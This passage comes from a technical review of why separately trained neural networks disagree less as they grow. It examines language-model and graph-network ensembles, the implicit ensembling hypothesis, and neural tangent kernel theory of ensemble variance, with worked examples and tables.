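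The Qwen ensemble is unusual, however, because each of its five pairs joins a Qwen2.5 model to a Qwen3 model of similar size, so the members differ in training data and recipe as well as in random seed. The exponents therefore describe how two generations of models diverge, which may not match how training runs that differ only in random seed diverge. Ensemble members that share part of their training, or that differ only in small adapters added to one model, disagree less than independent runs.

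The decline in language models is gentler than the word "collapse" suggests, but it is not clearly slower than the decline in image classifiers. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the score fell by three quarters on digits and by half on clothing as the parameter count rose about 760-fold. Those falls correspond to average exponents of about 0.21 and 0.11, close to the range for language models. The MNIST result looks dramatic partly because such a small task allows a very wide range of model sizes.

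In language models, much of the fall in measured epistemic uncertainty comes from easy predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate model was about them, then compared the same tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. As size increased, disagreement fell quickly on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones, so the hard ones made up a growing share of the total. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material, including chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics, and fell slowly there too.

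### Dependence on the irreducible loss

The spread can be measured directly, but calculating the visible share requires a value for E, and no one knows how predictable text is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E by fitting the losses of 28 ensembles, assuming that the visible and invisible parts both follow power laws. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. E cannot be higher than the lowest loss that any model they tested had achieved on the same text, so they used that loss as the top of the range.

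In the Delphi results, how the visible share changes with model size depends heavily on E. If E is 0.334, the share rises from 9.3 percent in the smallest models to 14.4 percent in the largest. If E is 0.260, it rises only from 7.6 to 8.7 percent. If E were zero, it would fall from 4.6 to 3.6 percent. Lowering E adds the same amount to every model's avoidable loss, so the avoidable loss shrinks by a smaller proportion as models grow.

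A floor of zero is not realistic, because it would mean that the context always determines the next token. But the trend reverses well above zero, at critical values between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte for the public families, with Qwen the lowest. These values are all below the estimated range, which favours a rising share. However, that range depends on an assumed formula, so it is weaker evidence against a lower floor than an achieved loss is against a higher one. A future model with a loss below 0.14 on this text would show that the visible share had been falling in all of the public families.

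A single power law for the whole avoidable loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. But under that law the avoidable loss falls faster than the spread, so the visible share would eventually exceed 100 percent. Since that is impossible, at least one of the laws must break down at some size, but the existing models are too small to show where.

In a separate test that did not require estimating E, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a much stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far each smaller model's predictions were from it in each context. By this measure, too, the visible share generally rose with size. At the largest size tested in each public family, the spread explained between 27 and 54 percent of the variation in this distance across contexts, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained between 10 and 27 percent. In the byte-level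 models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

This suggests that disagreement in larger language models still helps show where they are wrong, even as its average falls. The stand-ins, Qwen2.5-72B for Qwen and a larger Delphi model for Delphi, are imperfect because the comparison would miss errors that a whole family shares. The test therefore probably understates the invisible part.

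### Graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds or road sensors joined by roads. The most common neural networks for such data use message passing, in which each layer updates every node's internal description by combining it with those of its neighbours. After three layers, a prediction can depend on nodes up to three links away.

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested standard deep ensembles of graph networks on eight datasets, using ordinary networks with two to four layers and 20 to 512 units per layer. They found that the ensemble members disagreed little, but they did not vary network size systematically, so their results do not show that disagreement falls as networks grow. They nonetheless call the low disagreement "epistemic collapse".

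Their clearest failure is on PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds on a road network. The task is to predict speeds at unmeasured places and say how uncertain each prediction is. The table compares five methods by negative log-likelihood, which penalises both inaccurate predictions and misplaced confidence, and by typical error in speed. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error |
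|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline but had a much worse likelihood, because it was far too confident. Each network underestimated the noise, and disagreement between members could have compensated, but they hardly disagreed. The Gaussian process, a statistical method with an explicit assumption about how values vary across the graph, reported more uncertainty farther from the measurements. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured places. The Gaussian process scored much better by reporting more uncertainty in the right places, so the ensemble's low uncertainty here was a mistake and not a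 sign of knowledge.

On the other datasets, Vieira and colleagues measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. In classification, the gain was less than 1 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent in well-known studies of image classifiers. In regression, it was typically about 5 percent and at most about 14 percent. Ensembles of ten networks gave similar results.

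For classifiers, this gain can be converted directly to the spread, with a gain of 1 percent corresponding to 0.01 nats and a gain of 20 percent to 0.18. On the same scale, pooling the eight Pythia models with 405 million parameters raised the probability of each token by about 13 percent, so language models resemble image classifiers more than graph networks in this respect.

The comparison with vision is not entirely fair, because MolHIV left little room for improvement. Only about 3.5 percent of its molecules belong to the positive class, and a single network's loss was 0.115 nats, so even a perfect ensemble could have gained only 12 percent. CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, is a better test because it left ample room. Single networks had a loss of 0.929 and misclassified 29 percent of the papers, yet the ensemble's loss was the same to three decimal places.

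Where ensembles helped in regression, they did so mainly by averaging predictions rather than by improving uncertainty estimates. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its uncertainty with that of a randomly chosen member. This hardly changed the likelihood on two of the three datasets, so nearly all the gain there had come from averaging. The exception was Chameleon, where linked nodes often have different values.

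The ensemble members also agreed when the task became harder. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on nodes in loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested them on nodes in dense ones. On Artnetviews, a regression dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60 to 36 percent. The likelihood gain from ensembling stayed below 3 percent, although the members should have disagreed more as their errors grew.

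### Smoothing as an explanation

The ensemble's members had found different weights that produce almost the same predictions. Vieira and colleagues checked this by averaging the members' weights into a single network, which should work well if the weights are nearly the same. The averaged network generally performed worse than any one member.

Their proposed explanation is that message passing makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. At the training nodes, each member's prediction is close to the ensemble average, because every member has fitted the same labels. If predictions change little from a node to its neighbours, each member's deviation from the average must also change little, so it stays small except at nodes poorly connected to the training data.

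The argument becomes a bound once there is a measure of smoothness. The Dirichlet energy of a set of predictions z is the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all links between nodes i and j, so smooth predictions have low energy. If every member fits the training labels exactly, then

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ.

Here V is the variance between members, summed over all nodes, and ρ is an upper limit on the average energy of their predictions. E_min is the lowest energy that any predictions fitting the labels could have, so ρ − E_min is the most energy that can come from disagreement between members. λ measures how well the graph connects the unlabelled nodes to the labelled ones, and it is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected. A more general version of the bound allows for errors on the training labels.

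The smallest interesting case has three nodes in a row, with labels 0 and 1 at the ends and a prediction z in the middle. The energy is z² + (1 − z)², which has a minimum of 0.5 at z = 0.5. For this graph λ is 2, so if the average energy is at most 0.6, the variance of the middle prediction is at most (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05. If the members must be as smooth as possible, they all predict 0.5 and the variance is zero, even though nothing in the data rules out another value. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, λ drops to about 0.098, and an average energy 0.1 above the minimum allows a total variance of up to about 1.02.

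On this reading, the members agree because the architecture imposes on all of them the assumption that neighbouring nodes resemble each other. The low variance is partly justified if the assumption holds. If it does not, all the members make the same mistake, and the error is invisible in the sense that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use. Chameleon had the largest likelihood gain, which is consistent with this account. To fit that dataset, a network must predict differently for neighbouring nodes, which leaves more energy for disagreement.

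The bound is only a partial explanation. It limits how much members can disagree but does not predict how much they will, and it assumes that trained networks keep the energy low. Theory shows that message passing tends to reduce the energy, but large weights can offset this. The Bayesian network on PEMS used the same kind of message passing as the ensemble and produced much more useful uncertainty, so smoothing cannot fully explain the ensemble's failure there. The bound also applies only to predictions about individual nodes. On MolHIV and QM9, another set of molecules, the network makes one prediction for each whole molecule, and the members' close agreement remains unexplained.

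## Is a large network averaging over smaller ones inside itself?

Large networks probably do some averaging of this kind, but no one has shown that it is why they disagree less. Kirsch proposed the idea, which he calls implicit ensembling, as a cause that could apply to many kinds of network, unlike smoothing over a graph. It is a mathematical fact that averages over many separate networks agree with each other more closely than single networks do. Kirsch conjectures that a wide network is in effect an average over many smaller predictors, in which case separately trained wide networks should agree closely too.

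### Why averages agree

Suppose S groups each contain M networks, all trained separately with the same recipe. Network j in group i assigns probability pᵢⱼ(c) to class c. The prediction of group i is the average over its networks, p̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, and the pooled prediction p̄ is the average over the groups. If we treat each group as a single member of a larger ensemble, the disagreement score between groups is

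I_between = H[p̄] − (1/S) Σᵢ H[p̄ᵢ].

As M grows, every group's average prediction approaches the same limit by the law of large numbers. That limit is the average prediction of all the networks the recipe could produce. The groups' predictions then match the pooled prediction, the two entropies become equal, and the score goes to zero. This happens for every input, even those on which the individual networks strongly disagree.

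That disagreement has not disappeared. The score within group i is H[p̄ᵢ] − (1/M) Σⱼ H[pᵢⱼ]. When we average this over the groups and add the score between groups, the terms in H[p̄ᵢ] cancel:

I_between + I_within = H[p̄] − (1/SM) Σᵢ Σⱼ H[pᵢⱼ].

The right-hand side is the ordinary disagreement score of all SM networks, which does not depend on how we group them. The equation is the chain rule for mutual information. Making the groups larger shifts disagreement from between groups to within them, but the total stays the same.

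Kirsch's appendix misprints one limit in this argument. The mean entropy of the individual networks converges to the expected entropy of a single network, but the appendix gives the limit as the entropy of the networks' average prediction. With the misprinted limit, the total disagreement would also vanish, which would contradict the chain rule.

For example, suppose half the networks a recipe produces predict (0.9, 0.1) for some input and the other half predict (0.1, 0.9). The table shows the scores, in nats, with a very large number of groups, each made of randomly drawn networks.

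| Networks per group | Score between groups | Average score within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.281 | 0.368 |
| 12 | 0.027 | 0.341 | 0.368 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Someone who saw only the averages of groups of 12 would calculate a disagreement score of 0.027 and a mean entropy of 0.666. Under the usual interpretation, they would attribute nearly all of the uncertainty to noise in the data, although more than half of it comes from disagreement between networks.

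### Experiments with explicit groups

In the simplest demonstration, Kirsch fitted small networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, to four noisy points on a sine curve. Each test used ten groups of equal size, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 networks per group. The measured epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the groups grew, even far from the training points. There were always ten groups, so the fall came only from averaging more networks within each group.

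Kirsch describes the predictions as converging to the true curve. The derivation guarantees only that they converge to the recipe's average prediction, and four points are not enough to ensure that this average is right in the gaps between them. Where it is wrong, large groups will agree on the wrong value.

Kirsch found the same collapse in ensembles of random forests. A random forest averages over many decision trees, so an ensemble of forests is an ensemble of ensembles. The derivation predicts this result because it doesn't assume that the members are neural networks.

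A larger experiment used 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch calls them Wide-ResNet-28-1 in the text but ResNet-50 in a caption, which doesn't affect the comparison because every arrangement used the same 24 networks. Kirsch first treated them as 24 separate members, then as 12 groups of two, and so on down to two groups of 12. On the out-of-distribution house numbers in SVHN, the scores concentrated on smaller and smaller values as the groups grew.

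This experiment changes both the size and the number of groups, because larger groups mean fewer of them. When predictions are close together, the disagreement score behaves like a variance. Averaging over M networks divides that variance by M, and the scatter of S such averages around their own mean is, on average, only (S − 1)/S of the reduced variance. The expected score is therefore roughly proportional to (S − 1)/(SM). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for the number of members by multiplying by S/(S − 1), although they note that the correction is exact only under idealised conditions.

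The next table applies this approximation to Kirsch's arrangements. It gives the expected score as a percentage of the score for 24 separate networks.

| Groups × networks per group | Effect of averaging alone | Effect of averaging and fewer groups |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 × 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 8 × 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 6 × 4 | 25% | 22% |
| 4 × 6 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 × 8 | 13% | 9% |
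| 2 × 12 | 8% | 4% |

In the last arrangement, averaging reduces the score by a factor of 12 and having fewer groups nearly halves it again, so most of the collapse is due to averaging. The approximation is rough for house numbers, on which the networks may disagree strongly, but the maximum score also falls there, from 2.303 nats for 24 networks choosing among ten classes to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for two groups.

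The confound matters more for out-of-distribution detection. The AUROC of the score declined slowly as the groups grew, and Kirsch attributes this directly to the collapse. But shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the AUROC. Having few groups also makes the score noisier. With only two, the score depends on a single comparison, and two averages can match by chance even when the networks in them disagree. That noise could account for much of the decline. A cleaner test would use the same 24 networks but keep two groups at every size, from 2 × 1 to 2 × 12.

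### The implicit ensembling hypothesis

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does internally what these groups do explicitly. In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Kirsch proposed that the collapse "stems from implicit ensembling within large models". In the version published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Kirsch more cautiously presents implicit ensembling as "a possible explanation".

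The output of a network is a weighted sum over the units in its last hidden layer. We can always divide those units into K equal chunks, scale up each chunk's share of the sum by K, and write the output as the average of K chunk outputs:

f(x) = (1/K) Σ gₖ(x).

This is only algebra, and it holds for any network if we divide the constant term equally among the chunks. The conjecture is that the chunks behave like separate predictors whose errors partly cancel. Suppose each chunk's output has variance σ² across training runs, and the outputs of any two chunks in the same network have correlation ρ. Then

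Var(f) = (σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

If the chunks are uncorrelated, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to a tenth. If their correlation is 0.5, averaging ten reduces it only to 55 percent, and adding more chunks can never bring it below half. Whether widening a network makes disagreement collapse therefore depends on how independent its chunks are. The derivation for explicit groups assumes independence. Networks in a group train separately, but chunks of one network train together on a shared loss and usually depend on the same earlier layers.

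Kirsch suggests average pooling as another place where this could happen. Many image classifiers compute features at each position in a grid over the image and average them before the final layer. Since that layer is linear, the result is the same as computing class scores at every position and averaging those. The number of positions depends on the image size and the architecture, not on the width, so pooling might hide disagreement between parts of an image, but it can't by itself explain why the score falls when a network gets wider.

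### A case between proof and conjecture

For one simplified type of network, theory connects width and ensembling exactly. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature regressors, which resemble networks with one hidden layer whose units stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the output weights. The models have more units than training points, and they use the set of weights with the smallest total size among all those that fit the data exactly.

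Under mild conditions on the random units, the average of infinitely many models built from them provably makes the same prediction at every input as a single infinitely wide model. In a demonstration with six training points, the average of 10,000 models showed no perceptible difference from the infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble and a single model with the same total number of units also make similar predictions, and the difference shrinks as the ensemble members get wider.

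Because the average prediction in these models equals that of the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the expected squared distance between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. Disagreement between members therefore measures how far the prediction would move if the model gained capacity. When the random units have a bell-shaped distribution, the variance is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of units and N is the number of training points. With six training points, going from 200 to 400 units cuts the variance by about half.

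This partly supports Kirsch's hypothesis. The theorem shows that a wide model and an ensemble of narrow ones make the same predictions, at least when their hidden units are not trained. In an ordinary network the hidden units change during training, and the extra width may let the network learn something new. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on California house prices. Ensembles and larger single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors, but this does not establish that the larger network contains an ensemble.

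### Looking for copies inside trained networks

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues looked for averaging inside ordinary trained networks. They kept a random chunk of units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random chunks of each size, for networks trained on digits and on small photographs.

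Above a critical size, about 100 units for CIFAR-10, the chunks behaved like independent measurements of the same thing. Their excess error relative to a large ensemble fell as one over the square root of the number of units. Each chunk classified almost all the training images correctly, and a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer from a single chunk with small, nearly uncorrelated errors. Doimo and colleagues call such chunks "clones". The 512-unit layer they tested had room for about five.

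This is the most direct evidence that wide networks average over redundant parts, but Doimo and colleagues studied error, not disagreement between separately trained networks. Their clones hold the same information and differ only by small random noise. Averaging over the clones removes that noise, whereas averaging over separately trained networks can combine opposite conclusions. A network full of clones may therefore contain little hidden disagreement.

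Clones also appear only under certain conditions. Without weight decay, the chunks of a network trained on CIFAR-10 remained correlated, and their error did not follow the square-root law. ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet did not develop clones either, even with 8,192 units in the last layer. The widest network still misclassified about 8 percent of its training images, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that its last layer was too narrow to encode everything relevant more than once.

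Clones of this kind cannot be the only cause of collapse, because it occurs outside these conditions. Fellaji and colleagues found that the disagreement score still fell with network size on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they trained without weight decay. Disagreement also falls in language models, which are far from predicting their training text perfectly.

Language models may average over layers as well as over units. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each layer changes a model's internal description of a token. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the middle layers all made similarly small changes for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models, each layer changed the description less, and neighbouring layers' changes were only weakly correlated.

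If the layers are repeated attempts at the same task with independent errors, the part of the loss due to limited depth should be inversely proportional to depth, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. A fit to about 200 language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with that prediction. A rival account, in which layers take small steps along a smooth path, gave an exponent near 3 in small test networks after full training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism might produce the same pattern. Their evidence is also about loss and does not easily extend to disagreement between models, since Yang and colleagues found slightly more variance between deeper image classifiers than between shallower ones.

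### Where simple averaging fails

If wide networks were averages of uncorrelated parts, the disagreement score should roughly halve each time the width doubles. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports this rate for the variance due to random starting weights. In Kirsch's MNIST networks, the score fell much more slowly. Doubling their width lowered the score on Fashion-MNIST from 0.228 to only 0.225, rather than the expected value of about 0.114. At 128 times the original width, the score was 0.110, rather than about 0.002.

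Correlation between the parts would explain a floor, but it doesn't fit the early values. A correlation of about 0.48 matches the score at the largest width, yet it predicts 0.168 where Kirsch measured 0.225. The correlation might change with width, or the parts might differ between wider and narrower networks. Allowing for either possibility makes the hypothesis more flexible and harder to test.

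In language models, too, the spread falls more slowly than uncorrelated averaging would produce. If a model gets wider at fixed depth, its parameter count N grows roughly as the square of its width, so uncorrelated averaging would make the spread fall as N^−0.5. If depth and width grow together, the spread would fall as about N^−0.33. The fitted exponents are between 0.08 and 0.20 in magnitude. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues leave open what mechanism produces the power law.

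If wider networks merely averaged the probabilities of narrower ones, widening them would only regroup a fixed set of networks. Regrouping leaves the pooled prediction unchanged, so total uncertainty should stay the same, and the mean entropy of the groups can only rise as they grow. Christensen and colleagues instead found that the entropy of individual networks fell as their image classifiers grew. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the average difference in total uncertainty between clothing and digits shrank from 0.48 to 0.28 nats, and the difference in the disagreement score shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. The larger networks were therefore doing more than regrouping a fixed amount of uncertainty.

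A network could still average internally before the final step, which turns its raw class scores into probabilities. Suppose one part of a network would predict (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.5, 0.5). Their mean entropy is 0.375 nats. Averaging the probabilities gives (0.745, 0.255), with an entropy of 0.568. Averaging the raw scores gives about (0.909, 0.091), with an entropy of 0.306. Internal averaging can therefore make a network more confident than its parts are on average, and the chain rule no longer guarantees that the lost disagreement appears elsewhere in the calculation.

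Wide networks also seem to be better than averages of narrow ones. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reports that ensembles of narrower networks performed worse than a single wide network, so averaging out the random variation did not close the gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles of language models had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of parameters, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The larger models must have learned something that smaller ones lack even when averaged, which may be another reason why larger models agree with each other.

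### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Epistemic uncertainty collapse concerns how closely different networks agree on the same input. Two effects with similar names concern how a single network represents different inputs. Feature collapse occurs when a network represents different inputs too similarly, which can make its predictions overconfident. Neural collapse occurs late in a classifier's training, when its internal representations of the classes settle into a particular geometric arrangement.

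Kirsch uses the simpler experiments to separate averaging from feature collapse and neural collapse. The sine-curve task has no classes, so neural collapse cannot occur there, and random forests do not learn internal features as neural networks do. These examples show that averaging can make the uncertainty score collapse without either effect. They don't rule out a role for feature collapse or neural collapse when the score falls in wide image classifiers, where all three could occur together.

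### What would test the hypothesis

Researchers could test whether wide networks behave like groups of narrow ones by training ten networks that are eight times as wide as a narrow design, along with 80 narrow networks in ten groups of eight. If implicit ensembling is the main cause of collapse, the wide networks and the groups should produce similar disagreement scores on each image. Dern and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind for predictions. In those experiments, the predictions of ensembles, such as four ResNet-18 networks, correlated strongly with those of a single larger network, such as one four times as wide. But the predictions could match because both methods approach the same answer in different ways.

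Measurements inside the networks would be more informative. Researchers could hold the chunk size constant, train ensembles at several widths, and measure the disagreement between networks and between chunks of the same network. If averaging hides the disagreement, the chunks should continue to disagree, or disagree more, as the networks come to agree. If the chunks also come to agree, the wider networks have lost the disagreement rather than hidden it. The test should include out-of-distribution inputs, where hidden disagreement would matter most. Kirsch has extracted sub-networks that disagree from trained models, but acknowledges that this does not establish why wide networks agree.

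To show that averaging causes the collapse, an experiment would have to change the amount of averaging without changing the width. Turning weight decay on or off is one way to do this, because Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with it. If clones contribute to the collapse, the score should fall more steeply with width when weight decay is on. Fellaji and colleagues have already trained networks both ways, but their counts can't show whether removing weight decay made the fall smaller.

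## What decides how much separately trained networks disagree?

Separately trained networks disagree to the extent that differences from their random initialization remain after training. The networks initially differ in the function they compute before seeing any data and in how they will respond to the data. Widening them makes their responses more alike, but their initial functions shrink toward zero only if the designer also scales down the initial outputs as the width grows, which the usual setup does not do. Theory for very wide networks makes this distinction exact and shows that a claim Kirsch connects with the collapse needs correcting.

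### The infinite-width limit

A network's output is a weighted sum over the n units in its last hidden layer, and before training the weights are random. If their variance stayed the same as the network got wider, the sum would grow, so engineers usually make the variance proportional to 1/n. Each of the n terms then has a variance of about 1/n, so the variance of the output does not depend on the width. By the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of the outputs for any set of inputs approaches a bell curve as n grows. A random function whose outputs are distributed this way is called a Gaussian process, and an untrained, infinitely wide network is one draw from it.

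Training moves each weight in a very wide network very little, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting weights, at least for squared-error loss and small enough training steps. In this approximation, the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), determines how strongly a correction at input x′ moves the prediction at input x. The kernel depends on the random starting weights in a narrow network, but in an infinitely wide one it is the same for every random start and does not change during training.

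Kirsch takes this theory to mean that in the limit "networks converge to identical predictive functions regardless of their random initialization", so disagreement vanishes. Kirsch calls the link to implicit ensembling speculative but presents the convergence as established. However, one of the papers Kirsch cites for the convergence, by Lee and colleagues, proves something different.

### The starting function survives training

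Let X stand for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for the function a network computes before training. After full training, an infinitely wide network predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

Training corrects a network's initial errors at the training inputs, Y − f₀(X), and spreads the corrections to other inputs. The rule for spreading them is the same in every network, but the initial function f₀ differs between networks.

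Suppose two infinitely wide networks, A and B, are trained on a single input, x₁, with label 1, and a correction at x₁ moves the prediction at another input, x, by half as much. Network A starts with outputs of 0.8 at x and 0.4 at x₁, so its prediction at x ends at 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.1. Network B starts with −0.6 at x and −0.2 at x₁, so its prediction at x ends at −0.6 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.2) = 0. Both networks now predict exactly 1 at x₁ but still disagree at x, so more width cannot remove the disagreement.

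If the starting outputs at x and x₁ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the variance between trained networks at x is 1 + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. The variance is zero at x₁ and stays at 1 at any input the correction does not reach. Disagreement therefore disappears at the training data but remains away from it, roughly as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

Lee and colleagues checked the prediction with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs, at inputs on a line between two training examples, matched the formula throughout training. Kirsch's statement is therefore wrong for networks with the usual scaling of the starting weights. It is true only of the term Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, which every network shares. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan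 and Teh, 2020) separates this term from the rest of the network's prediction, which depends on f₀ and causes all the disagreement.

The surviving disagreement is not a Bayesian posterior, since Lee and colleagues found that gradient descent does not in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. Bobby He and colleagues proved that the variance of a standard ensemble lies between those of two Bayesian models. The model with the lower variance takes the distribution of untrained networks as its prior, which gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 in the example. The model with the higher variance uses the tangent kernel as its prior covariance. If the kernel equals 2 for each input with itself and 1 between the two inputs, this variance is 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5. The standard ensemble's 0.65 is close to the lower value here, and whether that is too low depends on which prior one believes.

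These results concern squared error, whereas the disagreement score compares class probabilities. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the analysis to classifiers and similarly finds that random starts still produce a spread of class probabilities at infinite width, and that this spread differs from Bayesian uncertainty.

### The part that width removes

At finite width, the kernel also varies from one network to the next, so networks spread their corrections differently. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the two sources. To a first approximation, the variance between trained networks of width h is

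Var(f) ≈ A + B/h.

The first term, A, comes from the starting functions and approaches a fixed value as the width h grows. The second, B/h, comes from variation in the kernel, including its interaction with the starting functions, and shrinks towards zero. If A is 0.65 and B is 65, the variance is 1.30 at a width of 100 and 0.72 at 1,000, and it never falls below 0.65. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that the kernel terms decline as 1/h in ensembles of 100 linearised networks, trained on 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

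A decline to a floor resembles Kirsch's MNIST results, in which the score on pictures of clothing fell by half and then levelled off. The match is only qualitative, because a constant plus a term in 1/h predicts a much steeper initial drop than Kirsch measured. The formula for an average over correlated parts has the same form and the same defect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also removed each source from networks trained in the ordinary way. To remove the starting function, they subtracted each network's initial output from its final one. To remove kernel variation, they gave every member the same starting weights, then made the members differ by replacing each one's starting function with that of a second, untrained network. They used the variance of simple networks trained on MNIST digits to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.974 with both sources, 0.924 without the starting functions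 and 0.988 without the kernel variation.

The ranking changed for WideResNet 28-10, a large image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Ensembles without the starting functions did better on most of the out-of-distribution datasets, so neither source is reliably more useful. But the experiment shows that the starting function still affects a realistic network's behaviour after its training loss has fallen almost to zero.

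### Shrinking the initial outputs

If both networks in the example with one training input had started at zero everywhere, both would have ended at 0.5. A scaling known as mean-field, or maximal-update, makes very wide networks start close to zero. It divides the sum over the last layer by the width instead of the usual square root of the width, so the variance of the initial output is proportional to 1/width. It also uses larger training steps to compensate, and the hidden features keep changing during training even at infinite width.

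Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate how much networks of this type differ. As the width grows, the networks all approach the same function, and the variance between them falls in proportion to 1/width. Kirsch's statement is correct under this scaling. In a test with 1,000 networks of 256 units, each trained on a single example, the measured variances closely matched the theory. Disagreement about the training example rose and then fell to zero. Disagreement about a second input remained, but was lower in networks whose features changed more during training.

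The same theory suggests why depth and width have opposite effects. Random variation in the internal kernels accumulates from one layer to the next. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that deeper ResNets vary slightly more, although Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated the accumulation for a much simpler network with only linear units.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. After equal training time, the wider networks disagreed more, because they learned faster and had moved further from their common starting point near zero. Among networks that had reached the same training accuracy, the wider ones consistently disagreed less. Experiments that train every width for the same number of passes through the data can therefore hide part of the effect of width.

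Many networks in use match neither limit. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), theory predicts that with the usual starting weights, the hidden features stop changing in the infinite-width limit if the training steps shrink at least in proportion to 1/width. If the steps shrink more slowly, the raw class scores grow without bound. Kirsch used the same settings at every width, so there is no reason to expect the MNIST networks to approach either limit in which the variance is known.

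### The same choice in a linear model

A linear model shows why the initial scale matters so much, and Young gives its ensemble variance exactly. The model predicts x · w, where x is a list of d features and w is a list of d weights. It has n training examples, with n smaller than d, so many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Each ensemble member starts from random weights with variance α² and is trained by gradient descent until it fits the data.

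The gradient only ever changes the weights along directions in which the training examples lie. With two features and a single training example, (1, 0), training sets the first weight and never touches the second. All members then agree about the input (3, 0). About the input (1, 1) they disagree by exactly as much as their second weights differed at the start. In general,

Var(f(x)) = α² ‖Px‖²,

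where Px is the component of x that lies outside the span of the training examples. The labels do not appear in the formula, and neither does the difficulty of the problem.

The length of Px is a reasonable guide to what the data leave open, but α² is a setting of the training procedure. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ², the correct Bayesian variance is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Starting weights a tenth as large as the true ones give 1 percent of the correct variance, and starting weights ten times as large give 100 times the correct variance. Young trained 256-member ensembles at eleven starting scales, using 60 features and 20 examples. The formula α²‖Px‖² predicted their variance with a median error of 1.9 percent, and the variance was correct only where α equaled τ.

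Young did not vary the size of the model, but the theorem makes the effect of size easy to calculate. If the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1, a new input has an average squared length of d − n outside the span of the data. The usual scaling corresponds to α² = c/d, for some constant c, because the variance of the initial output is then c at every size. The expected ensemble variance is

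c(d − n)/d = c(1 − n/d),

which rises with d towards c. The mean-field scaling corresponds to α² = c/d², and the variance becomes c(d − n)/d². This rises until d = 2n, where it reaches c/(4n), and falls towards zero after that. The table shows both for 20 training examples.

| Features (d) | Variance with α² = c/d, as a share of its limit | Variance with α² = c/d², as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
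| 25 | 20% | 64% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 80 | 75% | 75% |
| 160 | 88% | 44% |
| 640 | 97% | 12% |

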